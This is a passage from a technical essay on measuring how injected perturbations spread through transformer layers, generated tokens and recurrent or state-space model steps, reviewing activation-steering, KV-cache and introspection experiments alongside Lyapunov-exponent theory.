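At χ₁ = 0.9, the depth scale is 9.5 layers, so the squared difference falls to 37% of its starting value over 9.5 layers. At χ₁ = 0.99 the scale is about 100 layers, and at exactly 1 it is infinite. In the chaotic regime, a similar scale describes how fast the two inputs approach their final correlation. The team trained networks of 10 to 300 layers to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that training worked up to about six depth scales, which would be about 57 layers at χ₁ = 0.9.

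The depth scale is the layer axis's closest equivalent to a physical time constant, but it does not transfer directly to a language model. The theory covers random, fully connected networks whose neurons have bounded outputs. Jaca and colleagues cite later work in which residual connections, even before training, replaced exponential growth or decay with slower, polynomial growth or decay. An exponential fitted to a transformer's response may therefore give a depth scale, in layers, that means little outside the range of the fit.

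The theory is more useful for showing why experiments need an untrained control. An untrained, chaotic network with random weights can turn a tiny pulse into a large response that lasts to the final layer. Running the same pulse through an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the response comes from the architecture and the scale of the weights.

### Layers and milliseconds

The case for treating depth as time is strongest in studies of language. For *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. Seven of the patients had electrodes in the regions of interest. The team gave the transcript to GPT-2-XL and saved the vector for each word at each of the 48 layers.

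For every electrode and layer, they fitted linear models that predicted the brain signal from these vectors, with a separate model for each delay from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They then found the delay at which each layer predicted the signal best. If layer depth resembles time in the brain, later layers should predict best at longer delays. The table gives the correlation between layer number and best delay for the 1,709 words that GPT-2-XL predicted correctly.

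| Brain region | Electrodes | Correlation between layer and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

These correlations are high, and the team got similar results when they repeated the analysis with Llama 2. But the correlations measure only how closely the delays follow the order of the layers, not how well each layer predicts the brain signal. In the inferior frontal gyrus, layer 22 predicted the signal best. The 48 points in each correlation are also far from independent, because each layer produces its vector by adding to the previous layer's vector.

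Goldstein and colleagues addressed part of this concern by testing whether the order could arise from a smooth blend between early layers that mostly represent the previous word and late layers that mostly represent the current one. They built 10,000 sets of artificial middle layers by mixing the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers gave significantly higher correlations between layer and delay than the artificial ones, so the order reflects something about the intermediate processing.

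The time per layer varies between brain regions, so the delays give no single conversion rate from layers to milliseconds. In the temporal pole, the best delay moved across the layers from about 100 milliseconds before the word began to about 400 after it, or roughly 11 milliseconds per layer. The range was significantly narrower in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, so a layer corresponds to less time there, and near the auditory cortex the delays had no clear order. Activity before a word begins cannot be a reaction to hearing it. Goldstein and colleagues suggest it reflects either a prediction of the word or a trace of its context.

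It is also unclear what the layers correspond to in the brain. Goldstein and colleagues found the sequence within single regions, where the same tissue does both the early and the late processing. They suggest that such a region may be more like a recurrent network, which spreads its computation over time rather than over layers. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) questions the other common reading, that deeper layers correspond to higher regions of the cortex. It argues that this reading requires a coherent pattern across the whole brain, not just a few regions that best match different layers.

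This evidence is indirect for a pulse experiment because Goldstein and colleagues compared how a brain and a network process the same story without a disturbance. Two systems could pass through similar stages in the same order and still respond differently to a disturbance.

### Where layers fail as time steps

Each layer has its own weights, so the rule governing the response changes at every step. If a response falls after layer 30, the cause may be the number of layers since the pulse or something specific to layer 31. Giving the same pulse at several depths helps distinguish these causes. If only the number of layers since the pulse mattered, the responses would match when aligned to the pulse.

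The available results suggest responses to pulses at different layers would not match. In *Transformer Dynamics*, states displaced at the middle layers recovered, but those displaced at layer 0 did not. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time when the pulse was at layer 2, but no better than the 10% expected by chance when the pulse was at layer 11 or deeper. Later pulses also leave fewer layers in which to produce an answer. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the pulse's depth from that of the number of layers remaining, so a protocol should report both.

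Each layer runs only once per pass, so it cannot stop responding and then respond again, as a patch of cortex can. A pulse added after layer 10 cannot affect layer 5 within the same pass.

The axis is also short. Farid gives a usual range of 6 to about 100 layers and concludes that ideas about long-run behaviour, such as attractors (states that a system settles into), must be adapted to a limited number of steps. A PCI matrix from a 300-millisecond brain recording can have more than 100 columns. One from Gemma-2-2B has 52 if the pulse arrives at the input and each stage counts as a step, and only 26 if the pulse arrives halfway up.

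Depth is also a location in the network, which limits what can count as a channel. Layers cannot serve as channels, because each layer would have a value at only one step. For a 26-layer network, a matrix with layers as both rows and columns would have values in only 26 of its 676 cells, all on the diagonal. Individual neurons and attention heads cannot serve as channels either, since each belongs to a single layer.

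The channels must exist at every depth, so they can be either token positions or individual numbers in the residual stream. Positions are easier to interpret, but a short text has few of them. The stream has thousands of numbers and copies each one forward, which makes them the closest match to electrodes, though still a loose one. If early layers rotate a difference, activity moves from some of these numbers to others, and a plot would show it spreading across channels even though it stayed at the same token position.

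### What spreading means along this axis

At the pulsed position, a response spreads when the pulse changes what later layers add. This is further processing of one input, without movement through the text. A response can spread between positions only through attention. With full attention, it can reach every later position in one layer, as in the earlier 12-state example, so the layer at which it first arrives reflects the network's architecture. The layer at which it becomes large, or begins to affect the model's answer, depends on what the network has learned.

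Hahami and colleagues observed both kinds of spreading in one experiment. They injected a vector at layer 2 into one of five sentences and examined the last token position, where the model had to name the affected sentence. At layer 3, all 32 attention heads at that position increased their attention to the correct sentence more than to any other. The team also applied the model's output stage to the stream at that position. This gave the correct sentence in 28% of trials at layer 4, little better than the 20% expected by chance, 60% by layer 12, and a steady 72% from about layer 20. A time course of the injection's effect on the answer would therefore put most of the response more than five layers later than a time course of its arrival, which would put it at layer 3.

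## Generated tokens as time

A language model runs all its layers for each token it generates, so an experimenter can also plot the response against tokens, on an axis as long as the text. Unlike on the layer axis, a single neuron or attention head can serve as a channel. It can respond to the pulse, stop responding, and respond again fifty tokens later.

### From a pulse to a matrix

The experimenter runs the network on a prompt and applies a pulse by altering the network's state at one layer while it processes one token, often the last token of the prompt. For example, Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, added a vector for a concept such as "volcano" at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, at the last prompt token only. After the pulse, the network generates tokens without further changes, one forward pass per token, and the experimenter records the same channels at each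 pass. With 128 channels and 256 tokens, the difference between this recording and one from a run without the pulse is a matrix of 32,768 entries.

When the text is fixed, a pulse affects only the layers above it, so the channels that record the response should be there. One channel below the pulse is also worth recording to detect when the text changes, because its values with and without the pulse are identical, apart from rounding, until then.

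A pulse can last more than one step on this axis. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) adds the same vector to every token of a sentence, so the pulse lasts as long as the sentence, and a delay of a few tokens has no clear starting point. A pulse at a single token gives the delay a clear starting point but may have to be much stronger. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the maximum strength for a Gemma model was 5 when the vector was applied to all prompt tokens and 50 when it was applied only to the last one. For a LLaMA model, the figures were 5 and 80.

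*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that steering the same example with the same vector can change the text as intended, have no effect, or make the text degenerate, depending on which token the vector is applied to. A protocol should therefore try several tokens, much as brain researchers stimulate several sites.

### Cached states and chosen tokens

A pulse can influence later tokens through the cached states it alters or through the tokens the network generates afterward. Four runs separate these two effects.

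| Run | Cached states of the pulsed token | Later text | Difference from the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unaltered | Its own | None |
| Fixed-token | Altered | Copied from the clean run | Effect of the cached states |
| Replay | Unaltered | Copied from the free-running run | Effect of the text |
| Free-running | Altered | Its own | Effect of both |

In the replay run, the experimenter feeds the network the text it generated after the pulse, but leaves the pulse out. Comparing this run with the free-running one shows how much the altered cached states still contribute once the text has changed. The two effects need not add up to the total, because an altered state may have a larger effect after one text than after another.

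The simplest fixed-token design stops before the network generates any tokens. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds a concept vector at one of ten labelled tokens and asks the model which one was altered. It reads the answer from the scores at the first output position and compares that answer with the one from a run without the injection. Because there is no generated text at that point, only the network's internal states can carry the effect.

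A fixed-token run does not show which cached states carry the response. Every later token that attends to the pulsed token stores altered keys and values of its own, so many positions soon carry the response. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) describes two useful tools: blocking later tokens from attending to chosen positions, and setting the stored keys and values at those positions to zero. If an experimenter blocks attention to the pulsed token from the twentieth step onwards and the response continues, the tokens between the pulse and that step must be carrying it, because a late block does not undo what the network computed earlier.

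### How recomputation erases a pulse

A program can recompute all the keys and values from the text before it generates each token, instead of keeping them in a cache. Without a pulse, the two methods give the same result apart from rounding, because recomputing repeats the same calculation on the same tokens.

After a one-time pulse, generating text with caching does not give the same response as generating it without caching. Suppose a prompt has 10 tokens and the pulse alters layer 20 at token 10. With or without caching, the altered state influences the choice of token 11. To choose token 12, a program with caching processes only token 11, and the upper layers use the altered keys and values of token 10. A program without caching processes all 11 tokens again, and because the pulse is over, it computes the unaltered state for token 10. Without caching, then, the response drops to zero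 and stays there if token 11 is the same as in the clean run. If token 11 is different, the response continues, but only through the changed text.

The same pulse can therefore appear to last for one token with caching off and for hundreds with caching on. Both settings are valid, but they test different systems, since only the text carries over from one token to the next unless caching also preserves the stored states.

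The response also depends on the code that delivers the pulse. Researchers usually use a hook, a function that the program calls each time a given layer finishes. A hook that fires once behaves as in the example. If the hook stays on and targets token 10, it reapplies the alteration at each recomputation, and the response matches the one with caching. If it stays on and targets whichever token is latest, it alters every new token, so the stimulation is continuous.

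Even with caching on, serving software may discard a cache between turns of a conversation, or when memory runs short, and rebuild it from the text, which would erase the pulse partway through a recording. Software may also reuse the cached states of a prompt it has already processed. If the pulsed run comes first, the clean run can then reuse the altered states, which makes the response look smaller than it is. The experiments in *Positions Are Not Facts* avoid this by starting each condition from its own copy of the cache.

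In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) tried to make small models reason step by step by editing the cache. After a model had processed the prompt, they changed one token's stored keys and values at every layer, and the model then generated its answer. Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on maths word problems. The altered entries stay in the cache throughout the answer, so the intervention is more like planting a false memory than stimulating a cortex.

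Runs with and without caching can also produce different text when there is no pulse, because the two methods add numbers in different orders and computers round each sum. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the methods on three models. In the 16-bit format FP16, the texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs. In the more precise 32-bit format FP32, no token changed in 600 examples per model. The 100% figure calls for some caution, because most pairs already differed at the first generated token, which is surprisingly early for rounding errors to take effect, and the flip rate in FP16 was only about 1% in the direct comparison with FP32. Still, a researcher who switches caching off to test a pulse should also switch it off in the clean run.

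### Why the text changes all at once

Luick's fixed-token responses grew smoothly with pulse strength, but when the model generates freely, the pulse has no visible effect on the text until one token changes.

Suppose that at some step the clean run gives "but" a probability of 0.410, "and" 0.400 and "so" the remaining 0.190. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the program writes "but". A weak pulse shifts the first two probabilities to 0.406 and 0.404. The program still writes "but", so the text shows no response. A slightly stronger pulse shifts them to 0.404 and 0.406, and the program writes "and".

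Once the pulse flips a generated word, the network receives different input in the two runs from the next step on. The difference between their internal states, until then a faint trace of the pulse, jumps because it now reflects two different words, and later two different sentences. Its size after the flip depends little on the strength of the pulse.

The timing of the flip is also a poor guide to how fast the pulse travelled. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, with greedy decoding and no pulse. Between 49% and 100% of the texts diverged, depending on the model and task. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 answers to maths problems diverged. The median gap between the scores of the top two tokens was about 0.00001 where the texts split, compared with 5.9 at matched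 points in answers that agreed. The rounding error accumulated in earlier layers was no larger at steps where a token flipped than at steps where it did not. A long delay between the pulse and a flip may therefore mean only that the top token led by a wide margin at the steps in between, so a protocol should record the gap between the top two scores at each step.

Once the texts differ, comparing them step by step can mislead. If one text has an extra word, its later tokens no longer line up with the other's. In 24 of TinyLlama's 59 diverging pairs, the answers differed in length. Counting changed tokens can also greatly overstate how much the model's solutions changed, because different words can express the same solution. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write short programs in both formats, only 26.2% of the texts matched token for token, but 97.6% of the pairs either both passed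 or both failed the tests.

### Shared random numbers and rounding

Chatbots usually sample, meaning they pick each token at random according to its probability. In the example with the stronger pulse, two runs with separate random numbers would write different words 64% of the time. The two runs' probabilities barely differ, so almost all of these differences in wording would be due to chance.

Giving both runs the same random number removes most of the difference caused by random sampling. The program lays the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and writes the token whose interval contains the number. "But" covers the interval from 0 to 0.410 in the clean run and from 0 to 0.404 in the pulsed run, so the runs differ only if the number falls between 0.404 and 0.410, which happens 0.6% of the time. This risk still accumulates over a long text. If every token carried a 0.6% risk,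 the two texts would diverge within 100 tokens in 45% of pairs.

The candidates must also stay in the same order in both runs. Some sampling code sorts them by probability before sampling, which would put "and" before "but" in the pulsed run. The two runs would then produce different words 81% of the time despite sharing a random number.

Chodavarapu and Xu wrote their own generation loop so that both runs used the same seed, the number that starts a random sequence, at every step. The serving program SGLang now accepts a seed for each request and can reproduce sampled text, though this slows it by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

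Seeds do not control rounding, which can vary with the hardware and the number of requests a server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services give varying answers even with greedy decoding. The lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and received 80 different outputs, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. The outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that reasoning models often have nearly tied candidates for the next token, and that using FP32 removed almost all the variation between 12 hardware and batch settings.

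An experimenter therefore needs to measure how often the text changes without a pulse by repeating the clean run under the same conditions. A second control is to apply pulses of the same strength in random directions, which shows how easily any disturbance at that point would change a token.

### Experiments that follow an injection

Vitenko (2026) used this kind of control in *VERS* with Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, at paragraph breaks in its solutions to maths problems. A helper model described the network's state in words. Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted an expression of doubt, and a second helper turned both versions back into vectors. The difference between them, scaled to a quarter of the state's length, served as the pulse. Qwen then wrote 60 more tokens. At 200 breaks before ordinary paragraphs, the share of continuations that opened with doubt rose from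 8.8% to 35.1%, whereas a random vector of the same length gave 6.5%. The direction of the pulse therefore mattered, but the change appeared in the next sentence, so the test is little help in measuring how long a response lasts.

Another of Vitenko's tests bears on how long the effect lasts. The model had written 789 answers, totalling 1.93 million tokens, while receiving pulses at every paragraph break. Vitenko ran the same texts through the model with and without the pulses, which amounts to comparing free-running runs with their replays. For tokens directly after a pulse, the median ratio between a token's probabilities with and without the pulses was 793. The pulses could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and for these the median ratio was 1.00, with 99.1% of ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. Nearly all the lasting effect on the wording therefore seems to have come through the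 text. However, many tokens in a maths solution are almost certain whatever came before, so their probabilities could stay the same even if the states behind them changed.

Cached states can carry the identity of an injected concept when the task requires it. Fonseca Rivera trained DeepSeek-7B to report the concept injected at the last prompt token. Before training, the model got 1 of 240 trials right. Afterwards, it named 85% of 20 concepts that it had not seen in training, with no false alarms in 60 trials without an injection. The training reports all began with the words "I detect an injected thought about". Since this text did not indicate which concept to name, that information must have come through the cache. Accuracy fell to 55% when the pulse was two and a half times as strong, partly because the model began repeating itself.

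In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a large effect without any such training. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it built the cache for a first conversational turn with fixed text. They then removed the injection and asked, again in fixed text, whether a concept had been injected. With a document in the prompt that explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But the injection also shifted answers to some unrelated questions by up to 25.8 percentage points, mostly questions the model often gets wrong, so part of the change may reflect general uncertainty. The injection was also a very long pulse, since it lasted a whole turn.

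Noise can have its own effect on a model. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models could tell in which of two identical sentences researchers had disturbed their activations.

An injection can also change how a model later treats words it did not generate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), researchers put the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When they also injected a vector for "bread" into the model's states before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The reply was the same in both cases, so the altered states caused the different answers.

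The effects can reach further still. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested four models on five tasks and altered either the last prompt token alone or five tokens starting there. In two of the tasks, the alteration was meant to control the format of the final answer to a maths problem, and it often did so even though the model wrote out its reasoning first. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that the tests do not show whether the cache or the text carried the effect. Replaying the text generated under the alteration, but without the alteration itself, up to the point where the answer begins would help to distinguish the two.

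*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models needed fewer tokens to report that something had been injected than to name the right concept, and that wrong guesses came earlier than right ones. These numbers describe when a model writes a report, and the internal response may come much sooner. Few experiments plot the size of that response token by token, as Luick did with fixed, random text.

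### Lesions above the recording sites

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) made recordings along the token axis that look much like an EEG. They used GPT-2-medium, which has 24 blocks and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers. The model wrote 256 tokens after each prompt. At every token, Ugail and Howard saved 32 randomly chosen numbers from each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, which gave 128 channels.

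The experiment had five conditions, with 15 trials in each. In the first, the intact model answered prompts that called for reasoning, such as a request to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. In the second, it received instructions to repeat a word or phrase. In the third, it received the reasoning prompts, but a high sampling temperature made its word choices much more random. The last two conditions used the reasoning prompts on damaged models. In one, the researchers removed 12 of the 16 attention heads from each of blocks 20 to 23. In the other, they added random noise to the weights of those blocks.

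Ugail and Howard calculated two measures from each recording. The Hurst exponent describes how long fluctuations persist. It is about 0.5 when fluctuations are unrelated over time and higher when high values tend to follow high values. Metastability is how much synchrony between channels varies, measured here for waves with periods of roughly 7 to 20 tokens. They converted the Hurst exponent into a score that is highest when the exponent is 0.7, a value typical of waking brains. They then put this score and metastability on a common scale across all 75 trials and averaged them into an index called Ψ′.

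| Condition | Hurst exponent | Metastability | Ψ′ (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |
| High temperature | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Noise in weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |

The conditions differed overall (F(4,70) = 3.75, p = 0.008), and condition accounted for 18% of the variance in the index. After correction for multiple comparisons, reasoning scored significantly higher than high-temperature sampling. It did not differ significantly from repetition (p = 0.026 before correction), removed heads (p = 0.113) or noisy weights (p = 0.125).

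The standard errors are inconsistent with these tests. They imply a t value of about 7.9 for the gap between reasoning and repetition, but Ugail and Howard report 2.48. One set of figures must be wrong, so the strength of the result is uncertain. The broad pattern held when they used fewer channels or chose different ones at random, but it was less stable across depth. With only blocks 1 and 4, the model with removed heads scored 0.444 and the intact model 0.196.

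The position of the damage explains how such a reversal could happen. Blocks 20 to 23 lie above every recorded block, and information only moves upwards within a forward pass. The damage cannot reach the recorded blocks through the cache either, because block 10 reads keys and values that depend only on lower blocks. It can affect the recordings only by changing the tokens the model writes, which then enter at the bottom as new input. Ugail and Howard also attribute the early-block result partly to altered text.

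An intact GPT-2-medium reading the damaged model's text would therefore produce the same recordings, apart from rounding. In a fixed-token run, the damage would not change the recordings, and the difference in Ψ′ would be zero. So the comparison measures how the intact lower blocks process two kinds of text. Recording blocks 20 to 23 as well, with the text held fixed, would show what the damage does inside the network.

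The damage is also permanent, so it has no onset from which to measure a delay. Each trial produces one index for all 256 tokens, not a curve over time. The study therefore resembles a comparison of ongoing brain activity in healthy and injured people more than a measurement of the response to a pulse. It does show that a recording over tokens can supply enough steps and channels for measures borrowed from neuroscience, and that those measures can easily reflect the text instead of the damage.

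### A response mixed with new input

A response spreads along the token axis when a pulse changes what the network computes about later tokens or which tokens it writes. Each token is also a new stimulus, so input keeps arriving during the response. When the network runs freely on its own output, the stimuli differ after the first changed token. Most of the recorded difference may then come from normal processing of different words, much as two people's brain activity would differ if they were reading different books.

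Holding the text fixed gives both runs the same stimuli, but those stimuli still affect how much of the response appears and when. The altered keys and values may have little effect for many tokens, until a question makes them relevant. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the injection raised the probability of "yes" by only about 0.1 percentage points when the prompt lacked the explanatory document. A recording of the output alone would have shown almost no response. Yet the same injection produced a clear signal from about layer 58 to layer 62, which faded in the last few layers before the output.

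## Recurrent and state-space steps as time

Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network updates one persistent state at every step, using the same connection weights between its units each time. This makes it the closest match to a patch of cortex. A unit that receives a pulse can pass the change to other units at the next step, and they can pass it back later.

Neuroscientists already use recurrent networks to model cortex. *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics* (2025) models brain circuits this way and proposes the network's response function, a measure of how strongly it reacts to a disturbance, as a signature of consciousness. In recordings from the brain's surface, the response function changed markedly between waking, anaesthesia and recovery. In the paper, responsiveness is only a necessary sign of consciousness, so it would not be enough to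 show that a network is conscious.

### How one step passes a pulse to the next

Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, write the simplest recurrent update as

h_t = φ(V h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

Here h_t is the state at step t and x_t is the input. V holds the weights between units, U holds the weights from the input, and b is a constant. The function φ is non-linear, often tanh, which maps each unit's total input to a value between −1 and 1.

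Suppose an experimenter adds a small difference d_0 to the state at step 0 and gives the disturbed and undisturbed runs the same inputs from then on. One step later, the difference is approximately J_1 d_0, where

J_t = diag(φ′(z_t)) V

The vector z_t contains the units' total inputs at step t, and φ′ is the slope of φ at those values. J_t is the Jacobian of the step. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount by which unit i changes for a small change in unit j one step earlier. After t steps, the response is a product of these matrices:

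d_t ≈ J_t J_{t−1} … J_1 d_0

The response across a transformer's layers is also a product of Jacobians, but each layer has its own weights. In a recurrent network, every factor contains the same V and only the slopes vary. For example, a single tanh unit with V = 0.9 keeps 90% of a small pulse at each step when its total input is 0, because the slope there is 1. When its total input is 1, the slope is 0.42 and the unit keeps only 38%. The input can therefore shorten a response without any change to the weights.

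The Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate of the response per step over a very long run:

λ = (1/t) × ln(|d_t| / |d_0|), as t grows without limit

With an exponent of −0.1, a pulse shrinks by about 9.5% per step and halves every 6.9 steps. With an exponent of +0.1, a pulse of size 0.001 would reach size 1 after 69 steps if nothing stopped its growth. A network with N units has N exponents, for different directions of change, but the largest one determines how fast almost any pulse grows or shrinks in the long run.

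The sign of the largest exponent determines whether the response ends. If it is negative, the two runs converge. If it is close to zero, changes in some directions last for many steps. If it is positive, the network is chaotic, and a tiny pulse grows until the limited range of the units stops it. Vogt and colleagues applied this theory to networks that receive a stream of input, as most do in practice. Input sequences from the same statistical source give the same exponents in the long run. For a network trained to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, they averaged the exponents over 10 sequences of 100 steps, by which point the estimates had nearly stopped changing.

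A response that lasts only a few dozen steps can look quite different from its long-run average. Suppose each of two units keeps half its value at every step, and the second also sends four times its value to the first. After a pulse of size 1 to the second unit, the length of the difference over the first six steps is 4.0, 4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 1.3 and 0.8. The exponent is −0.69, the same as for a response that halves at every step, but this response stays above its starting size for five steps. A protocol should therefore report the measured time course as well as the exponent.

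### Networks that fluctuate on their own

Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, studied a recurrent network whose update includes a time step δ:

x(n+1) = (1 − δ) x(n) + δ W φ(x(n))

At each step, the state moves a fraction δ of the way towards the signals the units send one another through random weights W. Clark calculates each exponent by dividing the logarithm of the growth by the elapsed time (the number of steps times δ), so the exponents are rates per unit of time. Halving δ roughly doubles the number of steps a response takes but leaves its exponent nearly unchanged. Networks with different step sizes can therefore be compared, as long as the step size has a meaning in the model's equations.

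The network's behaviour depends on a coupling strength, g, which sets the size of the random weights. Below g = 1, activity decays to zero, and so does the effect of a pulse. Above it, activity in large networks fluctuates chaotically without any input, and neuroscientists have long used this regime as a model of spontaneous activity in the cortex. Such a network has the background activity that most artificial networks lack, but the effect of a pulse does not die away. A run with the pulse and an otherwise identical run without it diverge until they differ about as much as two unrelated runs would.

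An experimenter who averaged over many pulses, as in a brain recording, might still see the response end, because the differences between paired runs point in varying directions from trial to trial and largely cancel. Subtracting paired runs and averaging over trials can give very different durations for the same chaotic network.

Clark worked with the AI models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to derive the full set of exponents for very large networks of this kind, a problem that had been open for nearly four decades. The number of directions in which a pulse grows is proportional to the number of units. The exponents stay the same under any smooth change of coordinates, whereas PCI depends on which channels the experimenter records. They could therefore be used to check whether a difference in PCI between two networks reflects the choice of channels.

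However, exponents describe only very small disturbances. Clark cites networks of spiking neurons that recover from such disturbances but diverge after the removal of a single spike. Testing several pulse strengths would reveal this difference.

### A linear state and its step size

State-space models replace the non-linear update with a linear one. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, begin with an equation in continuous time, h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), and convert it into steps of size Δ:

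h_t = exp(ΔA) h_{t−1} + B̄ x_t

B̄ is B adjusted for the step size. In Mamba, A is diagonal with negative entries, so each number in the state decays at its own rate, a, and does not affect the others.

To find the response, suppose a pulse adds d_0 to one of these numbers and the inputs stay the same. The term B̄ x_t is then equal in both runs and disappears when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is

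d_t = e^(−aΔ) d_{t−1}, and after k steps, d_k = e^(−akΔ) d_0

Apart from rounding, this result is exact for a pulse of any size because the update is linear. The Lyapunov exponent is −aΔ per step. The following values are for a decay rate of 1.

| Step size Δ | Share of the pulse kept per step | Half-life in steps | Half-life in continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

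The response in the first row lasts ten times as many steps as the other, but the two are identical in the model's continuous time. The half-life of 0.69 steps is interpolated, because the model has no state between steps and the first recorded value is already down to 36.8%.

Gu and Dao's fast code for processing a whole text keeps these states in a small, fast part of the chip's memory and writes only the outputs to main memory. An experimenter needs to run the model one token at a time, or change the code, to alter and save the states.

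### How the following text sets the duration

Earlier state-space models used the same step size for every token. Mamba computes Δ from the input, so the text after a pulse helps determine how many tokens the response lasts. A large Δ largely erases the old state and writes in the current input. A small Δ preserves the state and mostly ignores the input, which is useful for a filler such as "um". The response after k tokens becomes

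d_k = e^(−a(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_k)) d_0

Suppose the decay rate is 1 and six tokens follow the pulse, each with a step size of 0.1. The state then keeps 55% of the pulse. If the last token has a step size of 3 instead, the state keeps 3%, even though the weights and the pulse are the same.

Durations vary widely even before training. Gu and Dao start the decay rates at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and set the constant part of the step-size calculation so that Δ falls between 0.001 and 0.1. Without the input's contribution to Δ, a number with a decay rate of 1 would have a half-life of between 6.9 and 693 tokens. A 50-token recording would show some responses finishing and others barely beginning to fade.

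Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, point out that each number in the model's state decays at a constant rate in accumulated time, the running sum of the step sizes Δ. The decay per token has no guaranteed minimum, because Δ can be arbitrarily close to zero depending on the input. In a small model trained on stock-exchange orders, the best lower bound they could establish for the step size was about 10⁻²¹. This is a worst-case bound, not a typical value, but it is far too small to guarantee that a pulse fades within any recording an experimenter could make.

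Accumulated time has three drawbacks as the model's equivalent of milliseconds. First, Mamba computes a separate Δ for each channel of a layer's input, so different parts of the state reach the same accumulated time at different tokens. A matrix with one time column for all of them would require interpolation. Second, the smooth decay is built into the arithmetic, so plotting it reveals nothing about what the network learned. Third, as *TIDES* (2026) emphasises, Mamba's step size is a learned gate with no connection to real elapsed time. *TIDES* proposes a different design in which Δ is the actual interval between observations and the decay rate depends on the input, which would make seconds a meaningful axis.

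### What happens outside the altered state

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon proved in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) that the largest Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba or Mamba-2 state-space layer is never positive. A small pulse to the layer's state therefore cannot grow exponentially, whereas it can in a chaotic recurrent network. They also tested the effect of rounding, which acts like a stream of tiny pulses. Switching from 32-bit to the 16-bit format BF16 changed Mamba's accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 0.48 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for Pythia transformers of similar sizes. The stable state gave no clear advantage in this test.

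The proof covers only the state within a layer, but a response can also spread beyond that state. An altered state changes the layer's output, which becomes part of the input to the layers above and may change their step sizes and what they write into their own states. In a free-running run, the output can also change the next token. A response that grows over many tokens in a Mamba model therefore probably involves later layers or the generated text.

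Humphries and Midgley bound how far such changes can move a single number in the state. Suppose two runs start with this number at the same value, their step sizes never differ by more than 10%, and the inputs pull it towards the same values in both, all between −1 and 1. The difference between the runs then stays within 0.2, however long the text is. For whole blocks, the bounds were more than five orders of magnitude larger than the changes that a deliberate search for damaging inputs could produce, so they are of little use for predicting the size of a response.

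### Responses that rotate

Newer models change the form of the response as well as its duration. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) compares three generations of Mamba. In the original, each number in the model's state decays at its own rate. In Mamba-2, all the numbers in a group called a head shrink by the same factor, so a pulse gets smaller but keeps its direction. Mamba-3 arranges the numbers in pairs and, as each pair shrinks, rotates it by an angle that depends on the input.

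Rotation can make a simple response look complex. Suppose a pair of numbers keeps 90% of its length per token and turns by 30 degrees, and a pulse of size 1 goes to the first number. That number falls to zero after three tokens, reaches −0.53 after six and is back at +0.28 after twelve. If an absolute value above 0.2 counts as active, the channel is active through token 2, silent at 3, active from 4 to 8, silent at 9 and 10, and active again from 11 to 13. Without rotation, it would be active continuously through token 15. The rotating response produces a less compressible row even though the pair's length shrinks at the same rate.

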